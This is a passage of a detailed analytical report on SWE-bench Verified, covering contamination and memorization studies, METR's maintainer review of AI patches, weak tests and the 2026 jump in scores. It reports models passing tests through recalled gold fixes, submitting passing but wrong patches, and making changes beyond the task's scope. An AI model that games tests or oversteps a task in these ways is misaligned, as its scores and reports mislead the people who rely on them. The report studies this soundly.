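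On each of the two Django examples, Opus 4.6 wrote the same patch all five times. It answered in about five seconds with no analysis, and in separate runs all ten of its patches passed the tests. On the Astropy task, it analysed the problem each time and produced five different patches, none of which passed. Song therefore classed the Astropy result as reasoning and warned that contamination depends on the model as well as the task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, which had tested the earlier Opus 4.5.

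The identical patches are weaker evidence than they seem, because both Django fixes are tiny and their issues make them easy to guess. One issue's title describes almost exactly what the new condition must do. The other's description, at least as Gemini recited it, includes the corrected pattern. A capable model might write the same few lines every time without having memorized them. Song chose the comparison tasks partly because fewer than half of the leaderboard systems had solved them, so the varied answers and longer analysis may just reflect harder problems. Easy tasks created after the model was trained would have made a better comparison. Song also acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalize from.

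Hickey (2026), in *SaltBench*, found hints of memorization in ordinary runs, where nobody was questioning the model. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 15 tasks, and six of those solutions were very similar to the gold patch. Under a rule Hickey set in advance, this result was indeterminate. Stronger evidence came from two tasks that the model failed, in which it wrote lines from the real fix before it had read anything that could have shown them. Hickey called the contamination "present and unquantifiable" and stopped using the benchmark.

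### Disguising the projects

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how much familiarity with a project helps a model, reported in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They kept the bugs and the grading but made the projects look unfamiliar. A translation program replaced each project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`, and converted the model's commands back to the real names before running them. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did.

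All four models they tested did worse in mini-SWE-agent, the plain scaffold:

| Model | Normal score | Disguised score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full benchmark. GPT-5.1's normal score is far below the 69.8% that Vals AI measured in the same scaffold, perhaps because Chen and colleagues kept the default settings.

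In the three models for which each change was tested separately, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. Most of the models' extra effort went into looking for the right code. On one Django task, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

A drop like this could occur just because odd names make any project harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks without the disguise and 19 with it. If it had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only 14 or 15 of the disguised tasks. This supports their explanation, but chance could have hidden a drop of four or five tasks.

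Their results also mix different kinds of knowledge. A model that knows where Django keeps its form code will work faster on any Django bug, including one reported after the model was trained. The disguise removes that advantage along with any memory of the specific fix. The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore better read as the value of everything the models knew about these projects, not just memorized answers.

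In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how often models showed signs of recall, a rate OpenAI had not reported. Reviewers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether it gave correct details they hadn't yet revealed. For every model, they found signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The higher figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which models can often do on unfamiliar tasks. The lower figure, at least 90 tasks, is closer to what people usually mean by memorizing a solution.

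### Removing the tasks a model may have seen

Wu and colleagues left the tasks alone and recalculated the scores without those that a model had probably seen. Their BenchChecker method has two steps:

1. They test whether a project was in the model's training data. They give the model the start of a piece of code and see whether it can supply a rare word that comes next. If it succeeds much more often than it would by guessing, they conclude that it trained on the project.
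2. They check whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. If so, they remove the task. They compare the code first and fall back on the benchmark's tests when the comparison is unclear.

On StarCoder2, an open model with public training data, the method caught 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. For the commercial models, the first step found all 12 projects in every model's training data. After the second step, 174 of the 500 tasks remained for the Claude 4 models and 149 for GPT-5.

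The top ten leaderboard entries as of October 2025 all scored lower on the remaining tasks. Their scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms, and most fell by roughly 8% to 11%. (A relative drop of 10% would take a score of 70% to 63%.) On tasks rated as taking one to four hours, every entry's score fell by at least 20%.

These drops overstate the effect of contamination, because the remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks rated as taking one to four hours make up 14% of the Claude 4 set, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Giving each difficulty band its weight in the full benchmark cuts the average drop for the ten entries from 8.8% to about 4.5%, or a little over three points of score.

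The result for longer tasks rests on very few cases. The best Claude 4 entry solved 14 of the 42 longer tasks before the filtering and 6 of the 25 that remained afterwards, about two fewer than it would have solved at its original rate. The ten entries also do not confirm the result independently, since they attempted nearly the same set of tasks and seven of them used a Claude 4 model.

The tasks that survive the filter may also be harder than others in the same band. A task survives mainly because the project later removed or heavily rewrote the repaired code, and such code may be unusually complicated. But the method could also understate contamination, because it can miss a model's exposure to issue texts and discussions.

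Seeing a fix in training clearly didn't determine by itself whether a model solved the task. All ten entries failed 30 tasks whose fixes their models had probably seen, most often because they changed the wrong part of the code, and all ten solved 61 tasks whose fixes had probably not been in the training data.

### Whether gains "increasingly reflect" exposure

OpenAI said that models had seen some answers and that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" how much a model was exposed to it in training. The second claim describes a trend, which OpenAI couldn't test by questioning one model from each company at one point in time.

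OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's results on the 31 almost impossible tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of GPT-5.2's gain could have come from memorizing them. The tasks are worth 6.2 points, and OpenAI's score rose by 7.2 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. If GPT-5 failed all 31 and GPT-5.2 solved them from memory in the run behind its published score, memory would account for most of the gain. If GPT-5 had already solved 25 of them, the other six would account for at most 1.2 points.

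The best available evidence suggests the opposite trend. Wu and colleagues applied their filter to each major model's best leaderboard entry, and the difference between full and filtered scores mostly shrank over time.

| Model | Release | Full score | Score on remaining tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 11.0 |
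| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 9.3 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 |

From GPT-4o to Claude 4, the full score rose by 29.6 points and the filtered score by 36.8. If memorization had driven a growing share of the gains, the filtered score should have fallen further behind. The comparison is rough, because each model has its own set of remaining tasks and stronger models lose less on harder tasks. It also ends before GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so it can't rule out a change in the months OpenAI was writing about.

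OpenAI's own scores provide a partial check on whether memorization explains the gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In log-odds, the gain on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found much less contamination, was nearly as large as the gain on SWE-bench Verified. If memorization had produced most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, the two gains would probably have differed more.

OpenAI's claim is more convincing for the last few points of the score. As models improve, a larger share of the tasks they still fail have narrow tests, which require details the task description omits. A model can't reliably deduce these details by programming better, but it can supply them if it remembers the fix. Memorization could therefore account for a growing share of new gains even if it contributed little to the total score. `edit_only` is one example of this, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

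Contamination also can't explain the slowdown the way flawed tests might, because memorized answers raise scores rather than hold them down. If exposure was contributing a growing share of the gains, progress without it slowed even more than the published scores suggest.

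## METR's review of patches that passed the tests

Hidden tests can also wrongly pass a patch that the project would reject. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of some of the benchmark's projects whether they would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human-written patches.

### How the maintainers judged the patches

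METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and models score about the same on them as on the full benchmark. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI did before it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The five models were the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

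The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. Apparently, the other 31 had failed, and METR included them as a check.

METR put each patch on GitHub in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers reviewed it there much as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The automatic checks that usually run on a pull request wouldn't work on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had already passed a set of tests. METR also made the review easier on the models by asking maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

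Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which these projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though they rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR treated the 68% as the most that any author could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

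On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If m is the unadjusted merge rate, then

m ÷ 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so m ≈ 23%.

The five models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. By the adjusted figures, they would have turned down about 42% of the passing AI patches, which METR rounds up to "roughly half".

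The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. With only 47 gold patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the gold patches, since they were already part of the project. But the gap is too large for either problem to explain, and it appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

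### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. The most serious was that the patch didn't properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own. Some other patches fixed the issue but broke something else. Others worked but were badly written, for instance too wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4, but the maintainers judged its code to be much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

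METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions about a project's conventions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The result means only that a model that scores 60% would not have had 60% of its patches merged without revision.

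### Did merge rates rise as fast as scores?

METR also fitted a straight line to each measure over time. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Excluding GPT-5 reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the finding weak evidence, which seems right.

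Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that the quality of passing patches stood still or got worse. On these tasks, the test score rose by about 28 points per year. If the maintainers had always accepted the same adjusted share of passing patches, 58%, the merge rate would have risen by about 16 points per year, or 12 fewer than the test score. METR's difference of 9.6 points per year is close to that. So the simplest reading of the trend is that merge rates rose roughly in proportion to scores.

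*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives a much gloomier reading. It looks only at the five merge rates, not the test scores, and sees "no evidence of any actual improvement" in them since early 2025. To support this, it compares three descriptions of the data. It fits each description to four of the models and measures how badly it predicts the fifth, using the Brier score (here the average squared error, so lower is better).

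| Description of the merge rates | Brier score | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| A steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One jump around the end of 2024, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

Both descriptions with a flat 2025 did better than the one with a steady rise, so the post concludes that language models had not become better programmers for over a year.

The test can't show that there was no improvement in the second half of the period, because it fails to detect improvement over the whole period. The description that fit best was the one with no improvement at all since June 2024. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of these tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and METR's own trend line for merge rates rises by about 18 points per year. All three descriptions are also off by 10 or 11 points, and their errors differ by little more than one point.

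Leaving out one model at a time also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when there are only five models. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the remaining four span about seven months, and predicting its merge rate means extending the line back another eight. Each model's adjusted merge rate is also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, because it comes from about 95 tasks.

The choice of models matters too. When *Are LLMs not getting better?* appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the series runs Sonnet, Sonnet, Opus, GPT-5, Sonnet, which mixes Anthropic's mid-sized models with flagship ones. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model, so its low merge rate near the end of the series may reflect OpenAI's style of code more than progress in 2025. The reader also noted that the series ends before Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step up.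 The post concedes that such a step may have happened, but replies that people had made the same claim throughout 2025.

METR also expressed its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Patches that passed | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
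| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last column is mostly useful for showing how much the maintainers' standard lowers every model's horizon. The benchmark's shortest band covers everything under 15 minutes, so the data can't really distinguish a two-minute horizon from an eight-minute one. METR warns against reading a trend into these numbers.

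None of this covers the models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, published in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers specified what they would require before merging a solution to each task. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest group of tasks, with 13.4%. Vals AI measured the same model at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode's tasks are much harder, so the difference isn't an update of METR's gap, but it suggests that a model near the top of SWE-bench Verified can still fall well short of what maintainers want.

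### The patches that failed the tests

For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. It based this on OpenAI's 2024 screening, which was meant to remove tasks whose tests reject valid fixes, and on its own check of 31 failing patches for 27 tasks. In that check, maintainers found only one task whose tests had rejected a valid patch.

OpenAI's audit, published a few weeks before METR's study, found dozens of tasks with tests that reject correct work, which undermines the first reason. The evidence for the second is weak. One task in 27 is 3.7%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, and METR had not picked the patches at random.

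If the assumption is wrong, METR's estimate of the merge rate is too low and its gap is too wide. Using its own figure of 3.7%, METR got similar results, and the gap shrinks by only about two points. For a harsher test, suppose that flawed tests caused 40% of the failures, which is about the upper limit that Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests implied for the leading models of late 2025. Suppose also that maintainers would merge those patches as often as the ones that passed, about 40% of the time. The models failed about 42% of the tasks, so the merge rate would rise by

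0.42 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 7 points, or about 10 after the adjustment.

The gap would then fall from 24 points to about 14. This correction is probably too generous to the older models in the study, because their failed patches were more often actually wrong. It would help newer models more, since they are more likely to have written a good fix for a task with a bad test. It would therefore also weaken the evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than scores.

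One of METR's results doesn't depend on the assumption. Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 40% of the models' and 68% of the humans'. Both rates count only patches that passed, so they would be the same even if the tests wrongly rejected some good patches.

### Tests that are too weak

Some of the patches that the maintainers rejected didn't work, so better tests could have caught them. Researchers had been documenting this problem since the benchmark's first year.

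In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested 877 passing patches from three systems that scored between 53% and 62%. They ran the rest of each project's test files, which the benchmark skips, and found that 68 patches, or 7.8%, broke something elsewhere in the project. One Django patch changed how the software encodes a user's session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. Counting such patches as failures lowered the three systems' scores by 4.5 points on average.

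Even running every test won't catch a fault that no test covers. In one SymPy task, a user reported that creating an ordinary point crashed when automatic evaluation was switched off. The error was about imaginary coordinates, though the point had none. With evaluation off, SymPy's check for an imaginary part was true for any input. The gold patch corrected the check. A system called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Its patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, but it also let through points that do have imaginary coordinates.

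To find more cases like this, Wang, Pradel and Liu had a language model write tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the AI patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable, so this figure is not an error rate. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were definitely wrong and 4 were right. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue didn't say what should happen. Counting only the definite errors, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by about 6.4 points.

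*UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. It reports 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passes. Correcting these errors changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

By the time of METR's study, the systems were stronger and researchers were searching more aggressively for weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write extra tests in two stages. The first stage added tests for code that the gold patch affects but the original tests never run. In the second, the model wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

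Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They also checked the new tests by hand, found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch, and corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Even the remaining tests may sometimes be too strict. The team's main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that didn't passed the original tests. The new test rejects them by using a password that isn't text, such as a number. A careful programmer might have thought of that, but the researchers' summary of the request doesn't mention it, which is the same complaint OpenAI made about wide tests. Stricter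 tests catch more bad patches but risk rejecting more good ones, so 19.8% is better read as a high estimate of the share of passing patches that were wrong.

METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches they reviewed, three times the share that further testing rejected. The two groups of patches come from different systems, but most of the difference is probably because maintainers also reject patches for clumsy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which tests can't easily detect.

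## Scores of 93.9% and 97% in 2026

The plateau ended on 7 April 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's post, when Anthropic published the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs, which was 13.1 points higher than Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier (80.8%). That increase was twice the whole field's gain over the six months that OpenAI had called slow.

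Vals AI has no result for Mythos Preview, but its mini-SWE-agent runs showed the same rise a little later. The best score went from 78.8% in February to 82.6% with GPT-5.5, 88.6% with Opus 4.8, 95.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 97.0% with Claude Opus 5. A dash in the table marks a missing result.

| Model | Developer's figure | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
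| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 95.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | 96.4% |

(Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8, which is why it can score slightly lower.)

By September, seven models from five developers had scored 95% or more in Vals AI's runs. High scores had also become cheap. Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek's model cost 10 cents, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, reached 92.0% for 2 cents. Opus 4.5 had scored 4.5 points higher in Anthropic's own setup than in the bare scaffold, but Opus 5 scored a point higher in the bare scaffold.

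If the best score had kept rising from August 2025 at the previous year's pace, measured in log-odds, it would have reached about 90% by April 2026. Mythos Preview scored higher than that, which put it about three months ahead of the trend. If the scores are taken at face value, progress paused for a few months and then jumped.

The record still appears to be 97%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research published up to October, gives that as the leading score. Anthropic reported 96.0% for Opus 5 in the body of its system card but left the benchmark out of the chapter's opening summary table. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

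At scores this high, the benchmark can't rank the leaders. Opus 5 solved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if it solved every task DeepSeek's model solved plus three more, which is the strongest evidence a three-task lead could provide, two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time. For Opus 5's four-task lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent chance is one in eight. Neither lead could be statistically significant in a paired test, whichever tasks each model failed.

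Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, had earlier called the benchmark saturated at 93.9% in a Hacker News discussion, though he said it was still useful for models that hadn't reached that score. Another user, gwd, replied that this missed OpenAI's complaint about bad tests and memorized fixes.

### How many flawed tasks the models passed

OpenAI's audit implies about 82 tasks with flaws that made them "extremely difficult or impossible". A score of 97% leaves

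500 × 0.03 = 15 failures.

Even if all 15 of its failures were on flawed tasks, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Mythos Preview averaged 30.5 failures per run, so it passed at least 51 or 52 of them.

| Model | Score | Failures | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 |
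| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

These are minimums, and the real numbers are probably higher, since the models must have failed some sound tasks. The zero for Opus 4.6 means only that the calculation gives no information about scores below 83.6%, the ceiling implied by the audit.

The top three models in Vals AI's list, from three different companies, had 52 failures between them, so all three passed at least 30 of the 82 flawed tasks. Counts other than OpenAI's lead to a similar conclusion. Opus 5 must have passed at least 53 of the 68 mismatched tasks that Wang, Xu and He found by hand, and at least 102 of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged.

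A pass on a flawed task is hard to interpret. A model that passes nearly all of these tasks either found the missing details somewhere or didn't need them.

### Memory, inference or a harsh audit

There are three plausible explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What the passing patches should look like | Results on new tasks with similar flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Models remember the fixes | They contain arbitrary details that nothing in the issue or code suggests | Much worse |
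| Models infer unstated requirements from the project's conventions | They get the missing detail right where the surrounding code points to it, and fail where it is arbitrary | Nearly as good |
| The audit called passable tasks impossible | They are ordinary fixes, and differ from one attempt to the next | Nearly as good |

Memorization is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because OpenAI had already shown that models had memorized some of the fixes. The pylint task about the data folder, which none of the top 30 systems of 2025 passed, would be a good test, because a model that hadn't memorized the fix could pass only by ignoring the user's request and happening to choose the right alternative. But this task could be among the 15 that Opus 5 failed, and Vals AI's results page breaks scores down by difficulty, not by task.

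Press (2026) rejected the memory explanation in June. He argued that if public training data gave models the answers, they would have done well from the start, but scores on such benchmarks begin near 0%. This shows that exposure isn't enough by itself, as Wu and colleagues also found, but exposure could still inflate later scores. A stronger model may recall more of its training data and may be better at recognizing when a partly remembered detail is the one it needs.

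Models could pass more of the flawed tasks by inference than OpenAI's description of them suggests. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, and the same line of the test file imports `get_visibility`, which already existed. A model that reads the file and names its new function in the same style has a fair chance of guessing the right name.

Wide tests also reward doing more than the user asked, a habit Opus 5 has. On FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code, its score falls at the highest effort levels because it makes changes that the task doesn't require, which the grader penalizes. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task's scope mostly fixed this. SWE-bench Verified doesn't penalize extra work, and in a case like the SymPy function, where the hidden tests cover two issues that the model never sees, a model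 can pass honestly only by doing extra work.

Many of the tasks in the audit were never impossible to pass. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 systems of 2025 were already passing about 30% of the tasks with flawed tests, and leaderboard systems had solved most of Wang, Xu and He's mismatched tasks at least once.

All three explanations are probably partly right, and for the same tasks. A model might use a name both because it has partly memorized it and because the name fits the style of the file.

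It is easier to estimate how much memory could affect the total. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, four models lost between 6 and 14 points. Opus 5 wasn't one of them, but a loss of that size would put it between about 83% and 91%. That is still above February's best score in the same scaffold, which was measured without disguising the projects. Familiarity with the projects on that scale would therefore not account for the whole rise since the plateau, but a drop to 83% would make the 97% less impressive.

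### Anthropic's search for memorized patches

The simplest way to look for copying is to count patches identical to the gold patch. The SWE-bench team wrote a script to do this in November 2025 and planned to question any entry with more than 20% exact matches. One old entry, Honeycomb, had far more matching patches than solved tasks. Its file held 2,236 patches instead of 500, probably because someone had uploaded the results for the full SWE-bench by mistake. The script misses a copied patch if even one variable name has been changed.

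Anthropic used a finer method for Mythos Preview:

1. A Claude model acts as an auditor. It compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the solution.
2. The auditor looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Its instructions tell it to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
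3. A separate rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.
4. If any attempt by any of the models looks suspect, Anthropic removes the task for all of them.
5. Anthropic then recalculates every model's score on the tasks that remain, and repeats this for every possible cut-off.

Using many cut-offs avoids choosing a single level of suspicion at which to remove a task. A cut-off of 1 keeps every task, and lower cut-offs remove more.

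Anthropic found some memorization. In one case, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the real fix and submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions. But the model kept a large lead over Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at every cut-off of the filter for suspected memorization. At a cut-off of 0.7, which Anthropic chose to catch as much memorization as possible, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of the three benchmarks, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

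Those figures limit how much of the gain could have come from suspect tasks. The filter removed 40 to 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, leaving 425 to 460. The lead on the remaining tasks was at least 13.1 − 3.5 = 9.6 points, or 41 to 44 tasks. The full lead was about 65 tasks, so the suspect tasks accounted for at most 21 to 25 of those, a third or slightly more.

Even that may overstate what the auditor detected. Correct patches tend to look more like the gold patch than wrong ones do, so a better model will attract more suspicion even if it has memorized nothing.

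However, as Anthropic added suspect tasks back in, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic says this is consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder tasks.

The system card first calls memorization "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later concludes that it "does not explain" the improvement. The numbers support the first, weaker claim. A third of the gain is too much to dismiss, and the data don't show that memorization contributed none of it.

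Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 survives without the suspect tasks, but that doesn't explain how the model passed flawed tasks. The model must have passed at least 51 or 52 of these, and Anthropic's filter removed 40 to 75 tasks, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks are in both groups. If the groups are mostly the same, memory could explain most of the passes that should have been impossible, and Anthropic's conclusion about the lead would still be correct.

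### The simulation that claims to find an error

kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, a short program posted on GitHub, set out to show that a model could pass Anthropic's test by cheating. The program invents results for 500 tasks. A stand-in for Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of them. A stand-in for Mythos Preview gets the same results, except that it also solves half of the tasks the older model failed, and does so entirely from memory. Those extra solutions get higher memorization scores. The program then removes suspect tasks and compares the two models, as Anthropic did.

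In this hypothetical case, the newer model is no more skilled than the older one, yet its lead hardly shrinks as the filter gets stricter. If Anthropic's method worked this way, the steady lead in its charts would not be evidence of greater skill.

But the program filters each model by that model's own memorization scores. When the newer model's memorized solutions go, they disappear from its record altogether, while the older model keeps the same tasks as failures. Anthropic says that it removes a suspect task for every model. That difference decides the matter, as the average leads implied by the program's own settings show:

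| Cut-off | Lead with separate filters (the program) | Lead with a shared filter (Anthropic's description) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nothing removed) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With a shared filter, the cheat loses more than half of its lead at 0.7 and nearly all of it at 0.3. Mythos Preview kept at least 73% of its lead at 0.7. So the objection fails as written. (The critic may have had some excuse. A caption in the system card is loose enough to suggest other ways of filtering, although the main text is clear.)

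A better objection is that the auditor may miss memorized solutions. If the newer model's memorized solutions looked no more suspicious than other models', its lead would also stay flat under a shared filter. A steady lead therefore means either that memorization added little or that the auditor missed it, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the auditor that would help decide between the two. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, tested their own method on a model with known training data.

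The auditor probably misses a lot. A model can remember that Django has a parameter called `edit_only` and still write all the surrounding code from scratch. Fixes in the easiest band average only five lines. Any competent patch that short might match the original, and the auditor has instructions to ignore such matches.

### Gains on other tests

Anthropic's second argument is that Mythos Preview improved on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. Its analysis gives no scores for these, but it publishes results for other public tests. If the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from general skill, similar gains should appear on other tests. The table gives the gains in log-odds. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to the issues. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and DeepSWE consists of 113 long tasks written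 from scratch to avoid contamination.

| Test | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Gain | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% to 93.9% | 1.30 | 88.6% to 96.0% | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% to 87.3% | 0.67 | 84.4% to 89.5% | 0.45 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% to 59.0% | 1.35 | 38.4% to 59.4% | 0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% to 82.0% | 0.88 | – | – |
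| DeepSWE | – | – | 59.0% to 68.8% | 0.43 |

A good part of the rise came from real gains in ability, because both models improved on everything, and memorizing 500 Python fixes can't explain that. *How good is Mythos?* likewise puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend on many other benchmarks.

But scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more than scores on most of the other tests, especially for Opus 5, whose gain there was more than two and a half times its gain on DeepSWE. Something seems to have helped on this benchmark in particular. Memorization is the obvious explanation, though familiarity with Django and SymPy would have a similar effect. Log-odds comparisons are also sensitive near 100%, where a handful of tasks can change the result substantially.

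The later scores have also received less scrutiny. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 still led Opus 4.6 without the suspect tasks, but didn't say how many tasks it had removed. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic refers readers back to the Mythos Preview analysis. The SWE-bench section of Opus 5's card doesn't mention memorization. Anthropic has therefore published no screening for the rise from 93.9% to 97%, even though nearly every task newly solved in that range was one that very strong models had failed.

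### Short and long tasks

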